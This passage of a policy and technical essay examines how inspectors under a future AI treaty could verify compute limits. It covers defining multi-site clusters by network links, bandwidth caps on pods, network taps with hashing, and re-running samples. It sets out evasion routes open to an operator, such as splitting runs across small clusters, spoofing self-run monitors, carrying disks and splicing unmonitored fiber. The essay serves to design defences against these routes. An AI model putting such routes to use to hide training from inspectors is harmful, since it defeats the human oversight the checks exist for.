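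An AI treaty could also require the operator to preserve all records from the moment of notice. Negotiators would then have to change another chemical weapons rule, paragraph 48 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection rules. It lets the inspected state log off computer systems and turn off devices that display data, to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Inspectors can still take samples at a chemical plant when this happens, but most of the evidence at a data center is on the computers.

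The remaining source of evidence is the staff. Baker and colleagues rate interviews and whistleblower programs as relatively simple and well precedented, but uncertain in their effect, which depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Moving a run of this size in a hurry would involve engineers on at least two campuses, and they would remember the move for longer than the machines kept records of it.

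### Whether a perimeter around one building is still enough

An operator could not remove a large share of building A's roughly 1,400 racks unnoticed before inspectors got in to count the chips. A small share might go unnoticed, since 1,000 chips fit in 14 racks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes detecting such removals with jointly monitored exits and cameras pointed at the chips, and estimates that monitored exits could be ready in less than two years.

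A perimeter around one building lets inspectors find out what the chips are computing only if recording began before the operator received notice of the inspection. The operator can stop a job in minutes and have another running within hours, so inspectors who arrive days later will see whatever the operator has chosen to run that week. Meters and logs already in place would show them the earlier work, but would give a full account only of jobs that stayed inside the building.

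Inspecting one building is not enough to judge whether a whole training run was lawful, however short the notice. Suppose the limit is again 25 million chip-days, and the company trains on the home campus for 100 days, then moves the run to C and continues on all 150,000 chips there for another 50. The home campus has supplied 20 million chip-days and C 7.5 million, so the run is over the limit although neither campus exceeds it alone. Perfect records from building A would account for only 10 million, a little more than a third of the total, because the rest of the run happened elsewhere.

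## Defining an AI site by how its chips are connected

A perimeter that covers a whole training run has to include chips in several places, so a treaty needs a rule for deciding which chips belong together. Governments and researchers have written several such rules, though not for inspections under any treaty in force. Most of them cover what companies must report or register, and a few determine who gets public money or a faster building permit. A few words in a rule can greatly change how it applies to the invented company's four sites.

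### One data center or any fast network

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make anyone with a large computing cluster report its location and total computing power. It also supplied a definition for the department to use until it wrote its own. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), a cluster had to meet three conditions:

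1. Its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
2. They were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s".
3. Together they could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second when training AI.

One H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the third condition sets a threshold of roughly 101,000 H100-equivalents. If each of the company's chips again counts as two, buildings A and B each have about twice the threshold capacity and campus C has three times the threshold capacity. Site D falls just short, at 99%. But the order did not specify a number format, and many AI chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so whether D met the condition would depend on which format the company used.

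The co-location condition made the order easy to apply, but it left out distributed compute. If the company divided C's chips among 30 distant buildings, each would have about a tenth of the threshold capacity. The company would not have to report any of them, no matter how fast the fiber connecting them was.

The same condition appeared in a separate rule, under which American cloud providers were to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce set its own criteria, a model counted only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster in a single data center. A customer could arguably have avoided the report by splitting the run between two data centers. The order's rule for developers didn't have this gap, because it counted a model's operations wherever they took place.

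In September 2024, Commerce proposed a permanent rule that dropped co-location and raised the network speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s. The notice in the Federal Register (2024) defines a cluster in two ways: the request for comments refers to machines connected by "networking" above that speed, while the text of the rule has "data center networking". Under the first wording, the 1 Tbit/s link between B and C clearly joins A, B and C into one cluster of 350,000 chips. Under the second, the company could argue that 1,100 kilometres of fiber is not data center networking and report two clusters. Commerce would have learned about all the chips either way, but the wording could determine whether inspectors have one perimeter that covers the whole run.

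Under the proposal, companies would have notified Commerce every quarter of the clusters they had acquired or planned to acquire within six months, then answered follow-up questions within 30 days. Commerce estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the limits. The proposal was based on the Defense Production Act, which also lets the government inspect premises, but it would have required companies only to provide information.

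President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, but the proposal was still on Commerce's agenda, at the final-rule stage, in September 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) also lists it as not yet final. A summary of a later agenda, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, does not list it as pending, completed or withdrawn. That summary covers only rules that affect trade, so the omission doesn't prove that Commerce withdrew the proposal. Commerce seems never to have issued a final rule. Its one known use of the order's reporting powers was a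 mandatory survey of AI developers in January 2024.

### Finding the connected groups

"Transitively connected" means that two machines can belong to the same cluster without a direct link, as long as a chain of fast enough links joins them. The phrase amounts to a short algorithm, which works for machines, buildings or whole campuses:

1. List every place that has chips, and the bandwidth of every link between them.
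2. Cross out the links that do not exceed the threshold.
3. Start at any place and follow the remaining links as far as they go. All the places on the way form one group.
4. Start again from a place that is not yet in a group, and continue until every place is in one.

Mathematicians call these groups connected components, and each group counts as one site. With a threshold of 300 Gbit/s, A connects to B and B connects to C, but D is left out because the link to it carries only 5 Gbit/s. A and C are therefore parts of one site even though no cable runs directly between them. The table shows the result for other thresholds.

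| Threshold | Sites | AI chips at each site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Gbit/s | ABCD | 400,000 |
| 25, 100 or 300 Gbit/s | ABC and D | 350,000 and 50,000 |
| 5 Tbit/s | AB, C and D | 200,000, 150,000 and 50,000 |
| 20 Tbit/s | A, B, C and D | 100,000, 100,000, 150,000 and 50,000 |

Any threshold from 5 Gbit/s up to just under 1 Tbit/s gives the same two sites, because the company has no links with speeds in between. If real operators' link speeds had as wide a gap, negotiators could settle on 100 or 300 Gbit/s without much argument.

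The choice between 300 Gbit/s and 5 Tbit/s can determine whether inspectors see a violation. The earlier run used 35 million chip-days on A, B and C, against a limit of 25 million. At 300 Gbit/s, A, B and C count as one site, which is over the limit. At 5 Tbit/s, they count as two sites that supplied 20 million and 15 million chip-days, and neither appears to exceed the limit.

Agreeing on the bandwidth figures is harder than finding the groups, which a computer can do for a million machines in seconds. Neither American text makes clear whether its threshold applies to each cable or to all the cables between two places combined. If each cable counted separately, the company could replace the link between B and C with ten cables of 100 Gbit/s each. At a threshold of 300 Gbit/s, C would then count as a separate site, even though it had the same capacity to train with A and B as before. A treaty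 should therefore add up the bandwidth of all the links between the same two places.

The definition should also specify when bandwidth is measured. Otherwise, after receiving notice of an inspection, the company could cut the B–C link from 1 Tbit/s to 250 Gbit/s, and C would no longer be part of the site when the inspectors arrived. Using the highest bandwidth of the past year would prevent this. Quarterly declarations like the ones Commerce proposed would give inspectors a record to check against.

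### Why no single threshold works

A low threshold puts unrelated computers on the same site. Suppose campus C also has a 400 Gbit/s link to a video-streaming company, which has a link of the same speed to a university's supercomputer. A threshold of 300 Gbit/s would put the university on the same site as building A, although the two have never exchanged data. Large cloud and internet companies do exchange traffic at such speeds, so a rule based only on a 300 Gbit/s threshold could well merge the data centers of several competitors into one enormous site. At 1 Gbit/s, the site would also include ordinary offices and some homes.

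A threshold that is too high treats sites working on a single run as separate, as 5 Tbit/s does with A, B and C. The point at which this happens depends on how often the sites synchronize. Two sites that synchronize every 400 steps need only 1/400 of the bandwidth they would need to synchronize the same model at every step.

Any threshold low enough to include site D would have to be below 5 Gbit/s, so it would also cover many universities and businesses that train no large models. This overlap will probably grow as better low-communication training reduces the bandwidth a run needs and ordinary internet connections get faster. A fast link is still a good reason to suspect that two places work together, but a slow link does little to rule it out.

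### MIRI's three tests and its memory limit

The draft agreement on superintelligence from 2025 takes a broader approach. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt risky work on superhuman AI until it can be done safely. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) quotes the draft's definition, under which chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three tests:

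- They are physically co-located.
- The bandwidth between their machines adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, and an international coalition would monitor it. Nine of the fictional company's chips would exceed this threshold. The American threshold was about 6,300 times as high.

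The executive order required a cluster to meet all of its conditions, but MIRI's definition requires it to meet only one of several tests, so each added test widens the definition. The third test adds D to the company's cluster whenever D trains with the other sites, however slow its link. The first test has odd results, though. If four small firms each keep five H100 chips in the same rented hall, they have a cluster of 20 that they must register, even if no cable joins one firm's machines to another's.

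The second test adds up bandwidth, so using many thin cables does not evade it. However, the total depends on which machines are in the group. Thirty machines with 1 Gbit/s each could pass the test when ten of them would not, so inspectors would have to choose a group of machines before they could test whether those machines counted as a group. Adding up only the links between two places avoids this problem, and the totals can be used directly in the algorithm.

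MIRI chose 25 Gbit/s so that ordinary people would never exceed the limit by accident. That speed is slower than the networks AI hardware uses but faster than almost any internet connection outside data centers. In April 2026, however, MIRI reported that in its simulations, an evader could split a large training run among many clusters that were each too small to register. The third test already made such a run illegal, but it was hard to enforce because anyone caught with one small cluster could deny that it was part of anything bigger.

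MIRI proposes fixing this with a second size limit, based on memory. Owners would also have to register a cluster if its chips had more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the equivalent of 16 H100 chips. Chips vary in how much memory they have for their speed, so a cluster could stay under the computing limit and still have room for a large model. A group of chips that trains its own copy of a model has to fit the copy and the associated calculations into its memory, so the new limit would restrict what each unregistered cluster can contribute, even if its chips are slow.

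MIRI says the change closes the loophole, but estimates that evasion would still be possible at nearly twice the cost and with five times as many clusters. These figures are rough because they come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to untested sizes. The extra clusters may well matter more than the cost, because each one would need visits from technicians, any of whom could report it. MIRI also expects that inspecting one cluster could reveal evidence of the others, but acknowledges that an evader can disguise the traffic between them.

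MIRI's explanation refers to "high-bandwidth memory", a type used mostly in data center chips, whereas the amended definition covers "accelerator memory" of any type. The broader term is better because volunteers have already trained a model on consumer graphics chips, which generally use other types of memory.

### Laws that count several places as one facility

At least one law now in force defines an AI facility with several sites. In January 2026, the European Union amended the rules of its joint supercomputing program to let the program support "AI gigafactories", very large computing facilities for developing and running AI models. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026) defines two kinds of distributed gigafactory. A "multi-site single-country" gigafactory has more than one physical location in one member state, and a "multi-site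 multi-country" gigafactory has locations in more than one member state. The amendment took effect on 20 January, according to the European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities* (2026).

The definitions set no minimum speed for the links between locations. A gigafactory counts as one facility because one consortium sets it up and runs it. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), a note on the draft, explains that negotiators added the two categories to allow a more distributed design, provided that one site is the size of a gigafactory by itself, for example with more than 100,000 advanced chips. If the invented company's four sites were all in the EU, the home campus would be big enough for them to qualify as one multi-country gigafactory.

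This law is about funding and gives no one a right to inspect, but it is a useful precedent because 27 governments have accepted that one AI facility can span several countries. An operator that took public money for a multi-site gigafactory would also find it awkward to tell inspectors that the sites were unrelated.

The Utah Legislature's *Data Center Definition (proposed)* (2026), which a committee heard in August, comes closer to a network definition. It treats several buildings as one facility if they are under common ownership, operation or control and work as an integrated system through shared electricity, cooling or "nonpublic network infrastructure". The buildings can be on different parcels of land, which need not be close together. A private line between B and C could therefore make the two campuses one facility if both were in Utah. Because the proposal sets no minimum bandwidth,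 the slow link to D might count as well.

Florida's SB 484, by contrast, applies to a data center at a single location with a peak load of at least 50 megawatts and does not add up one customer's loads at different locations, according to FSU College of Law's *The 50-Megawatt Threshold*. At the power draw estimated earlier for the home campus, a building with 5,000 of the company's chips would use about 10 megawatts. Thirty such buildings at different locations would use about 290 megawatts without coming under the law. A July 2025 White House order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, also relies on power and covers facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. Site D would fall just below that threshold, at about 98 megawatts.

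Power thresholds suit laws about grids and permits because a utility can measure the load at each location. They don't show which locations work together, so an inspectorate could use them to find places worth visiting but not to set the inspection perimeter for a run.

### Campus, region, operator or workload

Suppose this month one training run uses all the chips at B, C and D, while the chips at A answer customers' questions. The ideal perimeter for inspecting the run would contain only B, C and D. The table compares the perimeters that different definitions would give, assuming the company sells each of its three locations as a separate cloud region.

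| What defines a site | Resulting sites | Problem for this inspection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Campus | AB, C and D | Splits the run in three and includes A |
| Cloud region | AB, C and D | Splits the run in three and includes A |
| Links above 300 Gbit/s | ABC and D | Leaves out D and includes A |
| Common operator | ABCD | Includes A |
| Common workload | BCD and A | None |

A campus is the easiest of these to identify and a good unit for counting chips, but it doesn't cover all of a run that uses two campuses.

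Cloud regions are useful as a definition of a site because customers' contracts and bills usually name them. However, the provider decides which buildings belong to a region and may do so for commercial reasons that have little to do with training. A region can also be too small to contain a whole training run, even if it is much larger than a campus. Google's experimental run in four parts of the United States would probably have counted as at least four sites.

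Defining a site by its operator covers every run a company does on its own chips. In this example it misclassifies only A, but for a global cloud provider it would put hundreds of buildings on one "site", most of them irrelevant. It also fails when several operators work together, as in the academic run on supercomputers in three countries, which would have counted as three sites. A company could also try to avoid the definition by transferring D to a subsidiary, although Utah's phrase "under common control" would still cover D.

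Only the workload test gets the example exactly right, but inspectors can apply it only if they already know which chips are working on the run, which is usually what they have come to find out. If the company denies that D is involved, they have no grounds under this test for including D until they have evidence from inside. The answer can also change within hours, when A joins the run or D leaves it.

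A treaty could still use the workload test by requiring operators to declare every place that takes part in a large run. Leaving one out would itself be a violation. To draw a perimeter, inspectors could start from facts that are easier to check. If two places are under common control and have had more than 300 Gbit/s of bandwidth between them at any time in the past year, the treaty could presume that they are one site unless the operator shows that they have not shared a run.

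Under that rule, inspectors would begin with A, B and C, and the company could get A excluded by producing credible records of A's work. The streaming company and the university would stay out because someone else controls them. D would fall outside the presumption because its link is slow. To ask about D, inspectors would need a weaker right, like the one nuclear inspectors have for places that might be functionally related to a site, and some evidence that D had been exchanging data with C.

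## Monitoring the network links instead of the fence

Inspectors can group sites by their links to decide where to look, but this doesn't show them what crossed the links before they arrived. Some engineers propose defining a network boundary for a group of chips, made up of every data link that leads out of the group. They would list these links and control or record whatever passes through them.

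The list depends on which chips are in the group. For building A alone, the main entry is the 10 Tbit/s link to building B. For A and B together, that link is internal, so the main entry is the 1 Tbit/s link to campus C. A real list would also include customers' internet connections, the network that technicians use to manage the machines, and perhaps the cooling plant's controls.

A treaty could require the operator to cut each link, cap its bandwidth (how much data may cross it in a given time), or let inspectors record its traffic with a network tap. Cutting is the simplest, but chips with no outside links can't be used to answer customers' questions, so most proposals use either a cap or a tap.

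### Why a cap might separate training from serving

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) traces bandwidth caps to a 2024 proposal by Kulp and colleagues for a "fixed set", a small group of chips that have fast links to one another but are hard to network with chips outside the group. Copies of a model have to exchange gradients during training but don't need to communicate with each other when serving customers, so a cap on the links between copies should hurt training badly and serving very little.

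To estimate the difference, Sarbakysh and Moskvin use DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters:

training: 671 billion parameters × 2 bytes × 2 directions ÷ 10 seconds per step ≈ 270 GB/s

serving: 72 chips × 10,000 tokens per second × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 MB/s

They round these to 100 GB/s and 1 MB/s, a ratio of 100,000 to 1. In the units used for the company's links, training needs 800 Gbit/s, most of the capacity between B and C, and serving needs 8 Mbit/s, which is slow even for a home connection.

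Traffic volume distinguishes training from inference only between copies of a model. Within a copy, traffic is heavy in both cases, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that traffic within a server probably cannot distinguish them. Another option it suggests is one-way links, which would let chips holding a model's early layers send data to chips holding the later ones but receive nothing back. This would block the backward pass that training needs. It would probably require custom network equipment, and it is unclear how easily an operator could get around the restriction.

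### A test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested network monitoring on two rented machines, each with two NVIDIA A100 chips, joined by a 100 Gbit/s link. A small program on each machine reported that machine's traffic every 15 seconds while the machines ran different jobs.

| Job | Traffic between the machines |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary training of two small models | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
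| Low-communication training, synchronizing every 500 steps | Almost none, with spikes of 0.15 to 0.2 GB/s |
| Generating images | Up to about 0.7 MB/s |
| Answering in text | About 0.01 MB/s |

Generating video also stayed below 1 MB/s. Loading a model onto the chips before serving it was the only harmless activity that exceeded the limit. Inspectors could allow rare bursts, or require the operator to load models through a server that the inspectors trust and that checks the weights first.

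DiLoCo, a low-communication training method, reduced total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its traffic spikes still set off an alarm at 1 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that the mechanism withstands DiLoCo. Their test shows only that the alarm detects DiLoCo's spikes, because they never limited the link to 1 MB/s while DiLoCo was running.

A rough estimate from their figures is that an enforced cap of 1 MB/s would have made the low-communication run perhaps 20 to 30 times as long as the ordinary one. The low-communication run's 100 GB would take about 28 hours to send under the cap, while the ordinary run's 10 TB takes roughly an hour to an hour and a half at 2 to 3 GB/s. That is serious, but less than the 100-fold slowdown that Sarbakysh and Moskvin give as an example of a prohibitive one. Each synchronization would take much longer for a larger model. One full update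 of a trillion-parameter model, at 2 bytes per parameter, would take 23 days.

An operator might try to avoid the alarm by sending data at a steady rate, or in bursts between the 15-second samples. A second alarm, triggered by more than 2 GB in an hour, would slow both methods, since sending 100 GB without triggering it would take at least 50 hours.

The more basic weakness is that the operator runs the monitoring program on its own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable". They also monitored only the main network card and the connections inside each machine. Their test used four chips and small models, so it is weak evidence of how a commercial cluster would behave.

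The team did not test two other kinds of training that might fit under a cap. One adjusts only a small fraction of a model's weights, so there is less to send. The other is reinforcement learning, which consists largely of running the model. If the 79-fold reduction reported in *AuroraRL* carried over from its 8-billion-parameter model to one with a trillion parameters, sending an update at 1 MB/s would take seven hours instead of 23 days.

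Software monitors and limiters would take engineers only a couple of weeks to install, and they show inspectors how much data moved without showing its contents. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also report that Amodo Design, a hardware company, has prototyped a limiter that runs on separate network processors. Anthropic already uses similar limits to make its models' weights harder to steal.

### How small the capped group has to be

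A bandwidth cap at the edge of a campus would do little to prevent training across campuses, because customer traffic grows with the number of chips but gradient size doesn't. By Sarbakysh and Moskvin's figures, serving customers on all 150,000 chips at campus C takes about 24 Gbit/s. A cap at that level would still let C synchronize a trillion-parameter model with the home campus every 100 steps, which takes 16 Gbit/s. The cap has to apply to traffic in and out of each small group of chips, so that the chips at C can't easily train together.

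Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a design of this kind, which divides a data center into pods that are each just big enough to serve today's largest models. The example pod is a rack of 72 chips with 13.5 TB of fast memory. Its outside link carries at most 1 Gbit/s in each direction, averaged over a minute.

That is 125 times the limit in the four-chip test. Lucid Computing estimates that a fully busy pod could receive 5 or 6 MB/s of text, including overhead, and 30 to 60 MB/s if customers sent many images. A cap of 1 MB/s would be too low for such a pod, but a higher cap would make cheating easier. The company estimates that raising it to 10 Gbit/s would cut a cheater's slowdown to a tenth.

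The design has two further defenses:

- **Memory.** Training takes more memory than serving. A new model with 60 trillion parameters, about ten times the size the pods are meant to serve, would need at least 480 TB. That is 36 pods for a single copy.
- **Random routing.** All requests to a pod pass through a router that picks the pod at random. If an operator splits one copy among several pods, each intermediate result has to reach one particular pod, and with 100 pods it gets there only once in 100 tries.

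Lucid Computing estimates the resulting slowdown for such a model at 350 times or more. The estimate comes from an analysis the company generated with Anthropic's Claude, and the company had not yet built the system or tried to attack it when it published the design.

The company concedes that the design gives weaker guarantees for smaller models. At its figure of 8 bytes per parameter, training a trillion-parameter model needs 8 TB of memory, which fits in one pod. An update compressed to 4 bits per parameter would cross the capped link in about 4,000 seconds, the time taken by 400 ten-second training steps. Random routing would probably also be less of an obstacle, since every pod needs the same merged update. Nobody has shown that low-communication training works with the roughly 2,000 pods that campus C would have, but a treaty meant to stop models of that size shouldn't rely on this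 cap alone.

Operators would also have to accept that each pod could only answer requests, so a model that searched the web or ran code would have to do so through machines outside the pod. Lucid Computing expects this restriction to be fairly easy to accommodate for ordinary text services but much more disruptive for research.

### Recording the traffic

A cap depends on the volume of data, whereas a tap captures the data itself, so inspectors can later check what the chips were doing. The fullest plan for this comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI. It assumes that the operator and the inspectors work for rival governments and that neither trusts the other's electronics. A simplified version goes like this:

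1. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibers fused together, copies the light on each outside link.
2. A device behind the splitter turns each batch of traffic into a hash. This is a short code that changes if the data changes and that doesn't reveal the data.
3. Both sides receive the hashes. The operator calculates them again from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the device isn't sending out anything else.
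4. The operator keeps the original data, or whatever it needs to reproduce that data exactly, with a list of the jobs that the hashes belong to.
5. The inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the data behind them for checking.

The hashes prevent the operator from later swapping a training record for a harmless one, because the replacement would not match. An operator that can't produce the data fails the check. Notice of an inspection is therefore much less useful to a cheating operator, which gains nothing by spending 12 hours deleting records that the inspectors can still demand.

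Keeping the originals could be expensive on links that carry training traffic. If the link between B and C ran at full speed, one direction alone would produce about 10,800 TB a day, or more than an exabyte over a 100-day run. The link to site D would produce 54 TB a day. For serving, the operator could save space by storing customers' requests and recreating the answers when asked.

### Re-running a random sample

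Inspectors also need to know that the operator's account of the data is true. In Cankaya's design, the operator feeds the selected data into a sealed room inside its own data center. The room holds at least three small sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each set checks the data against the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the recorded output. If all the sets agree, a short verdict leaves the room and the data stays inside, which protects customers' secrets.

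Inspectors can learn a lot from a small sample. If a fraction p of the records is false and they check n of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 0.1% are false, they need 3,000 checks for the same chance. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many chips the operator has. If each record on the home campus stood for an equal amount of computing, 3,000 clean checks would show with 95% confidence that hidden work there used no more than about 200 of the 200,000 chips. These figures assume that checking a false record always exposes it. More importantly, the checks cover only traffic that went through a tap, so no number of clean checks can rule out traffic on an unlisted cable.

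Repeating a calculation exactly is hard because computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Cankaya argues that the operator can solve this for serving by recording the type of chip, the weights, the software, how the model was divided and how many requests the chips handled together. He has reproduced the calculations of a 4-billion-parameter model this way, using software he describes as a proof of concept.

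Training is harder to monitor than serving. For serving, the network boundary can go around a few hundred chips, and the taps record mostly questions and answers. For training, Cankaya says the boundary may have to include the whole cluster. Otherwise the taps must record gradients and checkpoints, probably by sampling the links at random because there is too much traffic to capture it all.

A run across A, B and C adds 1,100 kilometres of fiber that no one can watch continuously. Taps at B and C would show whether the data that left B reached C unchanged, but not whether another splitter along the route sent a copy elsewhere. Encryption would keep outsiders from reading that copy, but not the operator, who has the keys.

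Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed room. They would let the operator prove that it ran a certain calculation without revealing the data or the weights. Cankaya cites a system that takes 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. For a fleet the size of the home campus, that would be enough to rule out cheating on more than 0.028% of requests with 95% confidence. But current proofs don't reproduce the rounding of real AI chips, and leading models are far larger than the one tested.

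### What engineers have built

Network taps are ordinary equipment. Cankaya mentions that the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to capture and time-stamp its network traffic. But no one has yet built devices that rival governments could both rely on.

One obstacle is hashing traffic fast enough, which Amodo Design measured in *Network Traffic Hashing*. It sent artificial traffic at up to 400 Gbit/s to a server with a 32-core processor. Two of the three families of hash functions it tested kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but none kept up with the smallest packets, which were 64 bytes. A cheaper method, using a network processor's built-in encryption hardware, reached only about 162 Gbit/s because every packet had to pass through memory twice.

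The two faster families use a secret key. Amodo Design sees this as a possible advantage, because only the inspectors' device could then produce a valid hash. But in Cankaya's plan the operator recalculates every hash, so it would need the key too and might be able to forge records with it. The third function, BLAKE3, works without a key but reached full speed only with packets of 9,000 bytes. It gets faster with larger inputs, so hashing packets in groups, as Cankaya suggests, would probably help.

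At 400 Gbit/s per server, three servers could hash one direction of the link between B and C, and 25 could do the same for the link between A and B. Recording everything inside building A this way would be impractical, because if each of its 100,000 chips sent data at 800 Gbit/s, as at Fairwater, the operator would need two servers per chip. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, similarly finds taps most practical on a data center's outside links, where he estimates they would cost less than 0.01% of the data center's cost.

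| Part of the system | Status in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Software that measures traffic and raises alarms | Tested on four chips (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) |
| Bandwidth limiter on separate network processors | Prototype (Amodo Design) |
| Capped pods with random routing | Design (Lucid Computing) |
| Hashing at 400 Gbit/s on an ordinary server | Measured with artificial traffic (Amodo Design) |
| Compact hashing device with purpose-built circuits | Future work (Amodo Design) |
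| Exact re-computation of serving | Proof of concept on a small model (Cankaya) |
| Sealed room with three sets of computers | Design (Cankaya) |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes how taps could cover every data-carrying wire between a cluster and the outside world. Processors that are not mutually trusted would check each other's hashes. The working draft from MIRI says that this arrangement still needs engineering tests and deliberate attacks. According to *Fides*, an open-source test version of a tap, Amodo Design has graded 17 pieces of engineering work that taps and re-computation would require, rating four as active and six as not started.

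Attacks on a working system would be the most useful evidence. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to arrange them. The company would build the equipment, and a government-funded institute would try to defeat it. The institute would write its test plan without showing it to the company, and the results would be made public even if they were bad. One goal is to detect network traffic above an approved threshold.

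### Why the fence has to stay

A network boundary is only as reliable as its list of links, and software can't detect a cable that isn't connected to it, so someone has to inspect the building. The table shows how long it would take to move the home campus's 14 TB checkpoint out by several unrecorded routes.

| Unrecorded route | Time for 14 TB | Physical check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disks in a bag | As long as it takes to walk out | Search people and bags |
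| Unlisted 400 Gbit/s cable | Under five minutes | Compare the cabling with the list |
| Hidden 100 Mbit/s radio | 13 days | Open servers and measure radio signals |
| Faint signals at 1 kbit/s, for example through a power line | About 3,500 years | Add filters and electronic noise |

Inspectors can mostly ignore the last route, hidden signals, as a way to move checkpoints. Cankaya recommends limiting these signals to less than a few kilobits per second, because eliminating them completely is very hard. Short secrets, such as a new training method, could still leak at that speed, but this matters more to an operator worried about spying than to inspectors looking for a hidden run.

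Disks are a much bigger problem. Suppose the company had to obey a strict cap on the link between A and B. The chemical weapons rules would still let a technician carry disks between the buildings. Carrying a 2 TB update from one building to the other every hour would provide about 4.4 Gbit/s, nearly as much as the link to site D. If each step took 10 seconds, the buildings could synchronize every 360 steps, assuming that copying to and from the disks was fast enough.

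Cankaya therefore treats physical security as a precondition. His design requires continuous monitoring of everyone who enters or leaves, the devices they handle inside, the cables to the taps and the perimeter around the facility. Lucid Computing also wants cameras, locked enclosures, spot checks and an initial look inside every machine for undeclared wireless parts.

The physical boundary also has to enclose everything between the chips and the taps. On the home campus, the link to C passes through the fiber hut, 40 metres outside the fence. If inspectors put the tap there, the operator could splice another fiber into the buried stretch before it. Inspectors would do better to put the tap where the fiber leaves building B, or extend the perimeter to include the hut and the ground between it and the fence.

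### What inspectors would look for

With monitoring in place, inspectors check whether it covered every link and whether anyone tampered with it, rather than having to catch a forbidden job while it is running. Sarbakysh and Moskvin require the operator to vouch that every link was covered and that nobody tampered with the monitoring, and inspectors would need to confirm both independently.

To check coverage, inspectors could trace the cables leaving randomly chosen racks and compare them with the declared list. They could open some of the machines to look for extra network cards or radios. At the edge of the building, they would look for fibers that don't lead to a tap, including ones the operator describes as spare.

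To check for tampering, inspectors would look for gaps in the hashes, test the radio sensors and examine the seals. Cankaya suggests making the optical splitters easy to replace, so that either side can remove one without warning and take it apart in a laboratory. These checks would not require expertise in AI training, and they would reveal far less of the operator's confidential work than reading its job logs would.

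A short notice period would still help with some of these checks. An operator given five days' notice would have plenty of time to unplug an illegal cable and throw it away, although it couldn't fill a gap in last month's record. Cameras that record the cabling continuously would help more than getting inspectors there faster, provided that the operator can't edit the recordings.

Faults would be a constant problem. A hash might fail to match because the operator cheated, a stray particle flipped a bit in memory, or the software had a bug. Cankaya warns that if inspectors excuse every mismatch as a malfunction, cheats will go undetected, and that if they treat every bug as a violation, the agreement will collapse. He proposes measuring how often harmless faults occur before the system goes into use and agreeing in advance on steps for investigating the remaining mismatches, though his draft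 doesn't specify those steps.

### Consent, hidden sites and better training methods

Inspectors can't bring this equipment with them to a challenge inspection. It has to be running before the suspicious event, so the government and the operator must have agreed to it long before anyone suspected them. An AI treaty would have to make installation a condition of operating a large declared data center and count the loss of a tap or camera as a violation in itself.

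Governments would have to start early. Harack and colleagues' scheme for regulating data centers begins with building and installing special-purpose verification hardware. Cankaya wants equipment that can be installed in existing data centers within weeks or months. He expects governments and companies to accept it only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The estimate for taps on outside links is well below that, but it leaves out the cost of guards, searches and the sealed room.

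Another limit is that monitoring declared sites helps inspectors find a hidden site only if it works with a declared one. If the company had never declared site D, the list of links at campus C would still show a 5 Gbit/s connection going abroad. A hidden cluster that worked alone would have no such connection, so inspectors would have to find it through chip records, electricity use or intelligence.

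Progress in low-communication training could weaken caps more than taps. If new methods reduced the traffic between copies by another factor of 100, Lucid Computing's cap would have to fall from 1 Gbit/s to 10 Mbit/s to slow training as much as before. That is slightly less than the bandwidth Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate for serving text alone, so the cap would start to hurt honest operators. A treaty that began with caps, which are quicker to install, would need a date for reviewing them and a plan to have taps ready by then.

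## Inspecting several linked sites at the same time

Caps and taps work only where someone has installed them in advance. Without them, inspectors could still visit several of an operator's sites at once, leaving the operator fewer places to move a training run. Whether this works depends on how many sites they visit and when the operator learns which ones.

### The chance of picking the right site

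Suppose an operator has n sites, m of them are doing prohibited work, and inspectors choose k sites at random. The chance that they choose at least one of the m is:

chance = 1 − C(n − m, k) ÷ C(n, k)

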